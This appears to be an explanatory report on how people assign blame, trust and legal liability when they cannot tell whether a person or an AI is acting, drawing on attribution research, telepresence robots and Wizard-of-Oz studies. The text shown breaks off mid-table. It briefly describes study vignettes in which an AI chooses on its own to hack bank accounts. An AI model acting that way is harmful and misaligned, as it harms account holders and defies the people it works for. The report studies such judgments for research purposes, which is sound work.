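# Who Is Acting, a Person or an AI? How People and the Law Assign Responsibility and Trust When It Is Unclear

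## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Robots, chat accounts and automated web visitors may relay a person's decisions, act on an AI model's decisions, or do some of both. These often look the same from the outside, so people assign blame and trust before they know who was acting. Psychologists, robot designers and courts all encounter this problem. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 503 people in Britain, and 62.6% recalled a time when they could not tell whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Most of the situations they described involved customer service.

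### A rude message

Suppose Dana, who runs a neighborhood tool library, writes to a member to ask when they will return a borrowed drill. The reply comes from an account marked "AI assistant": "You have asked twice already. Try reading your messages."

The same two sentences could have reached Dana in four ways. The member may have typed them himself, in an account that an AI usually runs. He may have told the AI to write something curt and send it. He may have set the AI up months ago to answer his mail, asked it to be brief and firm, and not looked since. Or the AI may have been rude without being asked to, for reasons nobody chose, such as a habit left over from its training.

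The source of control is whoever or whatever chose an action at the time, whether a person, an AI, or both. If the member typed the message, he was the source of control and the account was a human conduit, a machine that relays a person's choices, whether or not onlookers know a person is making them. A telepresence robot, which lets someone be present in a distant place through a camera, screen and wheels, is usually an open conduit. In a Wizard-of-Oz study the conduit is secret, because a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe is autonomous. An autonomous machine chooses its actions without a person directing or approving each one. Under mixed control, a person and an AI each determine part of what the machine does, as when the member picks the tone and the AI picks the words.

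The member who configured the AI and left is harder to classify. The AI chose the reply, but under a setting he chose.

In this report, a pilot is a person who drives a remote-controlled robot live. An operator is a person who sets up and runs an AI agent (a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as posting, buying or writing code), whether or not they direct its individual actions. The research literature uses "operator" inconsistently. In the robot experiment in *AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025), the "human operator" is a pilot. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), the "operator" is a user who stays in charge of the work at all times.

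### Control comes in degrees

For decades, engineers have graded how people and machines divide control. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea equipment, and the levels of driving automation are a later descendant. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose five levels, named for the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead and gives preferences when asked. An approver only signs off on risky actions, and an observer can only watch.

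Their central claim is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, whatever its capability. A very able agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy, while a crude one that runs calculations unattended has a lot. So Dana would learn little about who chose the words from knowing which AI model the member uses. Users also change the level. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which describes a study by the AI company Anthropic, reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and that users give it more freedom as they gain experience.

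Four points on the scale matter most for Dana's message. A person who steers the AI live chooses every word. A person who approves drafts has seen the words and could have stopped them. A person who gives a one-off instruction knows the aim but not the wording. A person who only configured the AI beforehand may not know that Dana wrote. With each step, the person knows less about the particular act and has fewer chances to prevent it.

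Observers' judgments follow that loss of control, though not smoothly. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 British and American participants a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In one version the user ordered the hacking. In another the user asked the AI only to make money, and the AI chose the method. In the last, the AI chose both the goal and the method. Participants scored the blame of each party from 0 to 100:

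| Who chose what | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose goal, AI chose method | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose goal and method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Nearly all the change in blame came when the AI was allowed to choose the method. Letting it choose the goal too made no measurable difference. Even the user who had asked for nothing illegal still received about 50 points of blame.

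Blame also depended on whether a human or an AI was following the order. A human who obeyed an AI's order to hack the accounts received a blame score of about 87, compared with 47 for an AI that obeyed the same order from a human. Carro and Lagnado suspect that people see an obedient AI as having little freedom to refuse. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) supports this explanation with a workplace finding that observers of morally ambiguous teamwork shifted responsibility onto the human member because they thought the AI lacked autonomy. Beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain the shift. Other experiments had mixed results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Self-driving cars often received more blame, while a farm robot received less.

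All of these participants had an advantage over Dana because the hacking stories specified exactly who had decided what, while she has to work it out.

### How observers find a cause

Attribution is an observer's judgment about who or what caused an action, and why. The Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider made it a subject of study, above all in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). Later researchers took from him a distinction between causes in the person, such as character or ability, and causes in the situation, such as pressure or bad luck. Dana could decide that the member is unpleasant, or that he was having a terrible week. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, argue that Heider cared more about the distinction between intentional and unintentional behavior. Their point applies to Dana, because the member gave the instruction to be "brief and firm" but may not have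 meant to insult anyone.

Heider's early work was on how people perceive physical objects, and it fits this problem well. Sunlight is the medium that lets us see a house, but we say that we see the house because our minds attribute the pattern in the light to the object that shaped it. An account that relays a person's words is a medium in the same sense. Dana's difficulty is that the account may also be able to act on its own.

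A famous film that Heider made with Marianne Simmel in 1944 raises the same issue. It shows moving geometric shapes, and viewers described love, bullying and fights. Psychologists usually cite it as proof that people project minds onto anything that moves. Malle and Ickes point out that Heider planned the large triangle as a bully and the small shapes as a couple. On that reading, viewers were recovering a story that a person had conveyed through the shapes.

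In 1967, Harold Kelley turned Heider's ideas into a procedure, the covariation model, in which people attribute an effect to whichever possible cause is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. *The How and What of Why* (McArthur, 1972) first tested the model, using sentences such as "John laughs at the comedian" and adding three kinds of information. Consensus is high if almost everyone laughs at this comedian. Distinctiveness is high if John laughs at hardly any other comedian. Consistency is high if John has almost always laughed at this one.

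For the rude message, put the account in John's place and Dana in the comedian's:

- Consensus: do other people's assistants snap at Dana too? If they do, something in her own messages may be setting them off.
- Distinctiveness: is this account polite to everyone except Dana? If it is rude to all comers, the cause probably lies on its side.
- Consistency: does it snap at Dana every time? A single lapse suggests passing circumstances.

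McArthur's participants, 87 male Yale undergraduates, explained why John laughed at a comedian much as Kelley had predicted. When they learned that hardly anyone else laughed, that John laughed at nearly every comedian and that he always laughed at this one, 86% named John as the cause, compared with 24% of students who got no extra information. When they learned that almost everyone laughed, that John laughed at almost no other comedian and that he always laughed at this one, 61% named the comedian, compared with 18%. If John had rarely laughed at this comedian before, students were more likely to name the circumstances. Of the three cues, whether other people laughed had the least effect on whether students named John.

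From these cues, Dana can tell that the trouble lies with the account, but not what causes it, because a rude owner, a badly worded setting and a model prone to rudeness would all make the account rude to everybody, all the time. To separate these causes, she would have to read what the owner writes by hand, for instance, or watch how the same model behaves for other people, and she will rarely get the chance. If a polite account turns rude for one afternoon, that is a hint at best, since the owner may have taken over the keyboard or the company may have updated the model.

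McArthur also acknowledged that the study could not show whether people look for these cues unprompted. Students who got no cues tended to attribute behavior to the actor's own characteristics. Told only that Ralph trips over Joan's feet while dancing, they were much more likely to blame Ralph than Joan. An observer with this habit who encounters an account of uncertain authorship will also attribute its behavior to its author's characteristics, and will have to make assumptions about what those are.

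### Cause, blame, liability and trust

Finding the cause does not settle who is at fault. *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012) describes blame as the last of several judgments. An observer notices that an event broke a norm, decides that an agent caused it, and asks whether the agent did it on purpose. If so, the amount of blame depends on the agent's reasons. If not, it depends on whether the agent should have prevented the event and could have done so.

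The member who typed the insult therefore has to explain why he did it, while the member who configured the AI and left has to explain why he didn't check. Malle and colleagues give a similar example of how people come to blame someone who did not directly cause the harm, in which a dog bites a child in the park and its owner could have used a leash. It is also possible that nobody is to blame, because the member may have had no way to foresee the reply, and in this model only an agent that can understand norms and choose to follow them can be blamed. People disagree about whether an AI can do that, but participants in the hacking experiments readily blamed it.

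Malle and colleagues leave "responsibility" out of their model because researchers have used the word to mean causing, foreseeing, intending, having a duty and being at fault. They call it "a hopelessly equivocal concept". Many experiments on robots and AI still ask participants about responsibility, and their scores may mix several of these meanings.

Legal liability, a duty under law to answer for harm, is a separate matter. It usually requires a causal link to the harm, but carelessness can be enough, even without ill will. California's general rule, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes it, holds people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. California *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 1, 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from pleading that the AI caused the harm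 autonomously. The defendant may still contest causation or foreseeability. A court could thus hold someone liable for an act that most onlookers would attribute to the AI.

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something in the future. People can lose it without blaming anyone, as when a bathroom scale gives a different weight every morning. Dana may forgive the member completely and still refuse to deal with his assistant again.

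### Two ways to be wrong

Observers can mistake a person for an AI or an AI for a person. *A robot's sense-making of fallacies and rhetorical tropes* (2019) uses terms from signal detection, calling the first mistake a false alarm and the second a miss. It adds that each mistake leads people to misinterpret what they see, because they explain the behavior using what they know about machines or humans, depending on which they think is acting.

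Hriscu and colleagues measured both errors with one robot. Thirty-four people asked it for information and handed it packages, while either a hidden pilot or a language model supplied its replies through the same synthetic voice. Of 136 judgments, 71 were right, no better than guessing. Participants took the pilot for an AI in 50 of 68 interactions and took the AI for a person in only 15 of 68, so they answered "AI" about three-quarters of the time whether a person or an AI was replying. The pilots worked from a script-like document and had to type, which made them slow and formal, so this tendency may be weaker elsewhere. In a Finnish Turing test, where judges try to tell a person from a machine in conversation, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 17 correct final judgments in 36 games, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided.

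People can lose standing when others take them for an AI. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic professor and an autistic student who were falsely accused of using AI to write; the student attributed the accusation to her "formulaic" style. Online, people also use "you're a bot" as an insult. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, cites research showing that they increasingly do so to discredit and dehumanize opponents in political arguments. Elmas's own data cover more than a million checks that the public ran on Twitter accounts with a bot-detection service. The suspected accounts mostly belonged to ordinary, long-standing users, with a median account age of 1,418 days compared with 728 for Twitter accounts overall. Accounts that many people suspected also scored higher for automation, so the suspicion had some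 basis.

The same error can let a guilty person avoid blame and harm the reputation of others who weren't involved. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) told 684 people about a named assistant, either a human or an AI, that deliberately sabotaged its colleagues' work. Participants thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but their opinion of humans in general did not change when it was human. If the member typed the insult and Dana believes the label, Dana may think worse of other AI systems because of what he wrote.

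The harms of mistaking an AI for a person are more familiar. *RealityTest* lists misplaced trust in advice, the disclosure of sensitive information, and fraud. Dana may also resent a man who never saw her message. People often don't ask directly whether they are talking to an AI. When *RealityTest* asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say next to find out, only 31% of the replies included that question. Where control is mixed, "a person" and "an AI" are both partly wrong answers.

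Any disputed action of this kind raises three questions. Who or what controlled it? What did observers believe about that, and what cues led them to believe it? Who or what was blamed, trusted or held legally liable as a result? Suppose the member typed the reply himself, but Dana believes an AI wrote it because of the label. She therefore excuses him and stops answering anyone's assistant.

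## A telepresence robot that stands too close

Suppose the member with the overdue drill attends the tool library's annual meeting from home, through a telepresence robot. He greets Dana from the screen, and the robot rolls forward until the screen is a foot from her nose. He may have driven it there himself, or he may have selected Dana in the camera view and let the robot's software handle the approach, which stopped too close. Dana sees the same face and the same movement either way, and she steps back.

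### How a pilot and software share the driving

On a basic telepresence robot, the pilot does all the driving. Robohub's *TERESA project adds a vital component to human-robot interaction* (2017) explains that people who are physically in a room move through a crowd, keep a polite distance and make eye contact without thinking about it. A pilot has to do these things by hand while deciding whom to talk to and what to say, and the conversation suffers. The EU-funded TERESA project therefore built a robot that lets the pilot pick a person and do the talking while software steers through the group to that person, keeps a suitable distance during the conversation, and sets the height, direction and tilt of the screen.

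The designers also wanted the software to gesture. According to the project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the robot would sometimes copy the pilot, for example by turning a nod into a movement the robot could make. At other times it would act on its own, such as by turning to look at a speaker while the pilot sat still at a desk. A speaker who notices the robot turn will probably think the pilot is interested.

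This arrangement, which roboticists call shared autonomy, is a case of mixed control. Designers can divide the driving in at least two ways. With switching control, the pilot hands the driving to the software and takes it back later. With shared control, both influence the same movement, as when the software bends the pilot's course around a chair. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared the two for telepresence robots and found similar outcomes. The two differ more for someone in Dana's position, because with switching control a log could show who was driving when the robot stopped too close. With shared control, the log might show that both contributed, because the member pushed forward and the software let him come nearer than it should have.

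### Colleagues blame the face on the screen

People held the pilots who drove a telepresence robot remotely responsible for what it did, even when software did none of the driving. In *Now, I Have a Body*, Lee and Takayama (2011) studied three companies near San Francisco where remote staff drove an early version of such a robot around the office. They interviewed 20 people and shadowed pilots at one company, and surveyed 54 people across all three. Colleagues treated the robot partly as a person, using the pilot's name for it and making room for it in a group, and partly as an object, with some resting their feet on its base.

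The robot did not adjust its volume to the noise in the room, and pilots did not realize how loud they were. Many colleagues still described the pilot, not the robot, as too loud. Some shut their office doors when the robot was too loud, which upset the pilot. In the survey, people also thought it more polite to ask the pilot to lower the volume than to press the robot's buttons themselves, as though the buttons were part of someone's body.

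These findings come from a few offices, one of which belonged to the company that built the robot, so they cannot show how common such judgments are. Lee and Takayama left it to later experimenters to ask who is at fault when a robot damages something, and whether the answer changes once the robot can avoid obstacles by itself.

### The experiment on personal space

Standing too close is a convenient offense to study because nearly everyone notices it. The anthropologist Edward Hall, who coined the word "proxemics" for the study of the distances people keep, estimated that the intimate zone extends to about 45 centimeters. Researchers disagree about whether people forgive a robot more readily than a person for entering this zone. *Don't stand so close to me* (2012) reported that people compensated more, for example by moving away, when a robot came too close than when a person did. Later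 experiments found people more lenient toward robots than toward people.

A telepresence robot complicates this because a person appears through it. In *Blame my telepresence robot* (2017), van Houwelingen-Snippe, Vroon and colleagues asked whether a robot's bad manners would change what people thought of its pilot, and whether that depended on who seemed responsible. Each participant met several people who introduced themselves through a telepresence robot. The researchers varied whether the robot invaded the participant's personal space, and whether participants attributed its behavior to the robot or to the pilot. They then measured interpersonal attraction, roughly how much the participant liked the person on the screen. Each participant went through the different conditions (a within-subjects design), so the researchers could compare the same person's responses across them.

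The experiment began as a thesis, *Joint Effect of Attribution and Proxemics on Interpersonal Attraction* (2016). The thesis describes the method as Wizard-of-Oz, so the experiment varied who participants believed was in control.

Among the first 20 participants, the two manipulations had a significant joint effect on liking for the pilot (p = 0.007). The effect of the robot's closeness on liking depended on whom participants held responsible for that closeness.

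The abstracts give the strength of the evidence but not the direction of the effect. The paper's title suggests that a pilot keeps people's goodwill if they blame the robot, which is the most natural prediction. Another pattern would fit the same p-value. Standing close can be a sign of warmth, so participants might have liked a pilot more for choosing to come near, but not when the robot had chosen to.

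After the robot broke down, the researchers ran another 20 participants with a different one, and this time they found no joint effect. They left this second group out of the main analysis because the two robots behaved differently. Their review of the videos suggested that how accurately a robot followed its path affected whom people held responsible. Perhaps a wobbling robot looks faulty or badly driven, whatever people believe about who is steering it.

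This is thin evidence. An experiment with 20 people can reveal a large effect, especially when each person serves as their own comparison, but small experiments that reach significance tend to exaggerate the size of the effect. The researchers had a good reason to separate the two robots, but one group of 20 showed the effect and the next did not. Since everyone in the second group came later, the robot may not have been the only difference. The experiment supports the claim that liking for a remote person can depend on closeness and attribution together, but only for one robot in one laboratory. Designers can't use it to estimate how much less people would like a pilot. The lack of an effect with the second robot may be more useful to them, because it suggests that people judge by how a machine moves as well as by what they believe about its controls.

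### Changing only the description

Larger experiments have used no actual robot and varied only a written description of one. NC State's press release *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* describes one such experiment by Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan. They gave 164 people accounts of workplace failures involving a human and a robot, and asked them to divide the blame among the human, the robot and environmental factors. In some accounts the human operated the robot, and in others the human only monitored an autonomous robot.

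Humans received the most blame overall, followed by robots and then the environment. A non-autonomous robot received only slightly more blame than the environment, but an autonomous one received almost as much as the human. The press release says participants usually blamed the autonomous robot, but according to the abstract, it still received slightly less blame than the human.

Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, contrast this result with an experiment in which participants attributed more responsibility to partners they perceived as having less agency, whether the partner was a human, a computer or a robot. Agency means the capacity to reason and to control one's own actions. The two findings may be compatible, since Furlough and colleagues controlled what people read about a robot, while the other experiment concerned what people perceived in their partner.

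The telepresence experiment measured liking, which a description may not shift even where it shifts responsibility. In *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction*, Horstmann and Krämer (2022) had 394 people read about Pepper, a humanoid robot that commented on people's answers in a quiz. The story had eight versions, which varied whether Pepper's feedback was positive or negative, whether Pepper generated it autonomously or programmers had written it in advance, and whether the story introduced Pepper as a future assistant to humans or as a competitor.

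Participants attributed more agency, responsibility and competence to Pepper when they believed it had generated the feedback itself. Horstmann and Krämer had also expected people to be more forgiving of harsh feedback that programmers had written, but only the tone of the feedback directly affected how sociable people found Pepper and how they rated the interaction. The researchers see this as a sign of the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain behavior by character and underrate the situation. They cite an experiment by Jones and Harris in which a coin toss decided which side of an issue a writer had to defend, and readers still thought the essay expressed the writer's real opinion.

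Likewise, even if the member convinced Dana that the software chose the distance and that it was not his fault, she might still like him less. This goes beyond what Horstmann and Krämer tested, because their participants only read about the encounter and judged a robot, not a person speaking through one.

### Whether the robot's blame comes off the human

Furlough and colleagues asked people to allocate blame among several candidates, which may encourage them to blame one party less when they blame another more. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) had participants rate the robot and the responsible human separately. In their first study, 145 people each read eight short accident reports from a pool of 24 scenarios. In one, either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" was moving a metal rod that impaled a worker in the shoulder during a conveyor belt repair.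 The two versions were otherwise identical.

Calling the machine an autonomous robot raised the blame people assigned to it by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and its perceived agency by 0.27. Participants also rated a manager described as directly responsible for employees' health and safety. The label changed the manager's blame by 0.03 points, which was not a statistically significant difference. A second study, with 143 people, again found more blame for robots, by 0.35 points. Beliefs about robots' feelings did not explain this, since participants rated robots and machines almost the same on capacity for emotion and sensation.

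In the third study, Dawtry and Callan kept the label constant and varied how sophisticated a military robot was. People assigned more agency and blame to the more sophisticated robot after it was involved in a civilian's death. As in the earlier studies, the humans responsible for the robot's safe operation received about the same blame in both versions. The first two effects are small, though it is striking that changing a few words produced them at all.

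Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found the opposite. Their three studies, with 628 people in total, described cases in driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to harm. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and this effect did not differ between machines and humans. In the third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

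The findings most likely disagree because the humans had different roles. Dawtry and Callan's manager had a standing duty to keep people safe, and a more capable robot does not remove that duty. In Meier and colleagues' stories, a human and a machine both acted in the same event, so a fault by the machine helped to explain the harm and made the human's fault look smaller. A telepresence pilot fits both descriptions. The member is one of two contributors to the robot's movement, and he also chose to attend the meeting through a robot that sometimes misjudges distances.

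Physical robots make this sorting harder, because people also have to decide which part of a movement went wrong. In *Meet My Sidekick!*, Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented a wheeled robot with a camera head and one arm in three ways. One group met it as a single character. A second group met two characters, "Ping" and "Pong", who jointly controlled the whole body. For the third group, Ping controlled the head and wheels, while Pong controlled the arm and gripper and spoke through a separate speaker on the wrist. The characters were scripted, and the robot made the same planned mistakes for everyone. The researchers recruited 45 people but excluded 9, some because of unplanned robot failures, which left 12 in each group.

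In a sorting task, the robot failed to pick up one block and dropped another off the table. Eight of the 12 people who thought Pong ran the arm blamed Pong alone, while eight of the 12 who thought the pair shared the whole body blamed both. In a second task, the robot swept everyone's blocks off the table. The answers leaned the same way, with 7 of 12 in each group, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Moore and colleagues suspect that participants may have seen the sweep as a joint error because it required the arm to move and the base to turn. With groups this small, the results of the two tasks may also differ by chance. If the researchers are right, people can assign blame by body part only when each movement has a single controller, which is not the case when control of a telepresence robot is shared.

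Based on their results, Moore and colleagues suggest that designers could give the abilities most likely to fail to a minor character, so that people keep trusting the rest of the robot. A manufacturer could also use this technique to decide in advance who takes the blame.

### The moral crumple zone

When a complex system fails, the blame often falls on a person who barely controlled it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the system's reputation.

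One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but an indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, and the operators believed it had closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected mid-flight, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude had to handle a confusing situation. In both cases, public accounts focused on human error. The office worker whose robot was too loud was in a similar position, though a very mild one.

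Elish worked from accident histories, so the experiments help show how general the pattern is. Furlough and colleagues' results suggest that it is not inevitable, because their participants gave the robot a large share of the blame once they read that it was autonomous. Dawtry and Callan's results come closer to what Elish describes, because managers were blamed no less when the machine appeared to have more control. That does not prove that the blame was unfair, since the managers had a real duty to prevent accidents.

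Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung reversed the idea in *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020). They had people converse through a messaging app, with or without short replies suggested by an AI, and arranged for some conversations to go well and others badly. When a conversation with AI suggestions went badly, participants assigned the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have assigned to the person they were talking to.

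Hohenstein and Jung ran their experiment before ChatGPT, when the AI only suggested a few words, and later findings are less favorable to the human. Hohenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that people thought worse of conversation partners they suspected of using suggested replies. In the 2026 experiments on AI-human teams and on hacking, people also assigned much of the blame to the human.

Perceived autonomy alone cannot explain why these results differ, because people assigned some of the blame to a tool that suggests replies, which has less autonomy than almost any other AI. The difference more likely comes from who was judging. Hohenstein and Jung's participants were assessing someone they had just talked with, and may have welcomed an excuse for that person. The observers of the AI-human teams were outsiders with no such reason to be generous. No experiment here has tested this explanation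 directly, so it is still unclear whether an AI reduces the blame on the person behind it.

Dana has only the member's word for who was in control, and he has a motive to blame the software. Horstmann and Krämer describe an older experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people shifted blame for errors onto a highly autonomous robot but did not give it credit for successes. If the robot had stopped at a polite distance and turned toward Dana as she spoke, the member would probably not have mentioned the software.

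## Robovie, a robot run by hidden people, and the blame it received

Dana knew that a person was operating the telepresence robot because she could see his face on the screen. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, the person at the controls stays hidden. Researchers call this person the wizard, after the character in *The Wizard of Oz*, an ordinary man who works the controls behind a curtain.

### How the method works

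*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) credits J. F. Kelley with introducing the term around 1980, in doctoral work on computers that accept ordinary language. Other researchers had run similar studies before that, and the earliest example in Pettersson and Wik (2014) is from 1971. The method lets researchers study how people would treat a machine that nobody has built yet, or that would take too long to build for one experiment.

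The researchers first divide the work between the wizard and the machine. In *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025), a field study of a street robot that got stuck and needed help from passersby, one researcher drove the robot and worked its moving parts with a gamepad. A second listened through a video call and answered by putting preset phrases on the robot's screen. Wizards can also do much less. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), an experimenter stood in for the automatic part of the system, but software computed the arm's path so that it moved the same way for everyone. When a robot talks, the wizard usually chooses lines from a script and decides when to play them.

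The researchers then have to keep the wizard hidden. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026), people had five-minute conversations with a robot about topics it suggested. The wizard left the room while each participant came in, so the two never met. Between conversations, the researchers told participants they were changing the robot's system. At the end, they asked whether a human could have been controlling any of the systems. They then debriefed participants by revealing that a human had and offering to introduce the wizard.

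For years, researchers often left out details readers needed to judge such studies. Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed 54 experiments published between 2001 and 2011 in the main outlets for human-robot interaction research. About 91% limited what the wizard could make the robot do, but only 11% limited what the wizard could understand. Because a wizard can understand mumbled speech, even a robot with a strict script may seem to understand speech very well. Only two of the 54 experiments (3.7%) reported measuring the wizard's mistakes, and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand.

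Riek proposed guidelines for reporting these details, and some researchers now follow them. *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of why people refuse free gifts from robots, discloses that its only wizard was the main researcher, who knew the hypotheses. A wizard who hopes for a certain result can unintentionally make it more likely, for instance by answering some people faster. The paper also describes the script, which was the same for everyone, and what the researchers did with the data when the wizard made an error.

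### The robot that miscounted

*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known study of blame to use a wizard. Robovie, a humanoid robot from the Japanese laboratory ATR, spent 15 minutes with each of 40 undergraduates and cheated them out of $20. The wizard, a person in a nearby office, controlled the robot's speech and movement.

The team later published its script in *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013). Robovie greeted the student by name, asked to shake hands, showed off a bonsai tree and asked the student to move a ball out of its way. It complimented the student's shoes and apologized for a joke. In another scripted exchange, an experimenter contradicted Robovie about where the tree came from, then remembered and admitted that Robovie was right. Each student had therefore seen the robot win an argument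 with a human before the game began.

The game was a visual scavenger hunt. The student picked a card listing 20 items and had two minutes to spot them around the room and call them out while Robovie kept count. Finding seven would win the student the $20. The researchers had tested the game beforehand to make sure everyone would find more than seven. After the experimenter left and the two minutes ran out, Robovie said that the student had found only five.

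When students objected, the hidden operator chose from a stock of replies. Robovie could say "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that", or suggest that the student had seemed nervous. If a student asked it to list the items, it answered that it had kept track only of the number. If a student asked for the experimenter, it said there was no need, because it was responsible for the decision. A second experimenter ended the scene when the student gave in, went silent for ten seconds, raised their voice in anger, or began repeating the same argument.

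Most of the students argued with the robot, although a person had rigged the test. Some accused Robovie of lying or cheating, as Heather Gary, one of the researchers, recalled in Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*. The manual's examples of objections range from "I thought I found more than five items, Robovie" to "You cheated!" and "I think you rigged the test."

An experimenter then interviewed each student for 50 minutes. The students rated how responsible and how accountable Robovie was for the mistake, on scales from 1 to 7. They also rated a human who made the same mistake and a vending machine that failed to return the right change. Sixty-five percent held Robovie at least somewhat morally accountable. On average, the students held it less accountable than the human and more accountable than the vending machine.

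Their other answers also put Robovie somewhere in the middle. Ackerman's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reports that they split about evenly between calling it a technology and calling it something between a technology and a living being. Half thought it was conscious, but only about 30% thought it had emotions. Live Science reports that 63% said they could generally trust it and 78% said they would forgive it if it upset them, even though it had just denied them a prize they had won.

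"At least some" accountability can mean very little. The comparison was also uneven, because the students had just lost money to Robovie but only imagined the human and the vending machine. Still, most students did not regard Robovie as a broken appliance after it treated them unfairly.

### Blame for words that a person chose

The researchers wrote Robovie's lines, and the wizard decided which to play and when. Robovie was therefore a human conduit, and the students were holding a machine accountable for the choices of people they did not know about. One student, unaware that the wizard was there the whole time, told the interviewer that it did not feel stupid to keep talking to Robovie after the experimenter left, "even though nobody was there like watching the study".

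The students were right that someone had knowingly given them a false count, but wrong about who had done it. The model of blame that Malle and colleagues proposed requires an agent that can follow norms, and the person controlling Robovie from a nearby office was such an agent. The students' ratings indicated that a human who made the same mistake would deserve more blame than Robovie, so the disguise moved the blame to the robot and probably reduced it. However, a student who learned that a person was controlling Robovie would also have learned that this was an experiment, and might have excused everyone.

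The script may also have raised the 65% figure. Robovie repeatedly told objecting students that it was responsible for the decision, and the interviewer then asked them how responsible it was. The experiment had no comparison version without those lines. *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness* (Gary, 2014), a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, describes an experiment by Short and colleagues in which a robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors. People tended to see a malfunction when the robot announced the wrong winner, but they tended to see intention, and held it more responsible, when it changed its hand after the throw. Robovie's false count was also an announcement, so its arguing afterwards may have persuaded students that the count was more than a malfunction.

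Kahn's team wanted to know, and measured, how people judge a humanoid robot that appears to act alone. They did not measure how people judge a robot once they learn that a person was running it. In the interview, after the accountability ratings, the interviewer mentions that someone else thought a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, and asks if that is right. The interviewer then reveals that it is and asks if the student is surprised. The interview form has no second accountability rating after this. A second rating could have shown whether the blame moved to the person controlling Robovie, spread to the whole research team, or partly stayed with the robot out of habit.

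### Who suspects a wizard

If participants guess that a person is behind the machine, their answers no longer show how people respond to a machine, so careful researchers check for this suspicion. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) used a conversational AI that was really a person. To avoid planting the idea, the researchers asked how participants thought the system worked, without mentioning a hidden human. Two people read the answers separately and identified the same 13 participants (10.4%) who suspected one. In most of these cases, typos or slow replies had given the person away. Other participants were sure it was a machine. One, a programmer, explained that the bot had a vocabulary that it checked against a database.

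The researchers dropped the 13 doubters from their analysis. That makes sense for studying how people treat an AI, but it means the published results describe only the people who were deceived. A study of blame under uncertainty would do better to include the doubters.

Slowness is an unreliable clue to whether a person or an AI is acting. The hidden pilots in Hriscu and colleagues' experiment were slow too, and participants usually took them for an AI. Delays led some people to suspect a human in one experiment but may have made the human seem more like a machine in another. How people interpret a delay probably depends on what they expect of an AI.

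Sound can also reveal a robot's hidden operator. In trial sessions for *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023), participants could hear key presses and mouse clicks that matched the robot's movements. The researchers added random clicks, but participants still worked out that the researchers might be controlling the robot. The researchers then built a nearly silent rubber remote that fit in a pocket, and wandered around looking at their phones while they used it. After that, none of the participants suspected anything. Whether a robot seems autonomous can therefore depend heavily on how well its operator is hidden.

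### Telling people about the hidden person

Gary tested directly what happens when people know about the wizard, with the same robot but with credit for good work in place of blame for harm. Eighty adults recruited online read about a session in which Robovie helped a man named Matt to design a Zen rock garden. Everyone saw a photograph of a hidden room and read that an experimenter had sat there. Half read that the experimenter only monitored the recording while Robovie spoke, moved and made eye contact on its own. The other half read that the experimenter controlled all three. Then everybody watched the same four-minute video and rated how much credit each party deserved for the design ideas, from 0 to 6:

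| Credit for ideas | Robovie acts on its own | Hidden person controls Robovie |
|---|---|---|
| Robovie | 3.05 | 1.33 |
| Hidden experimenter | 0.88 | 4.05 |
| Matt | 4.83 | 4.40 |
| Robovie's designer or programmer | 3.98 | 2.75 |

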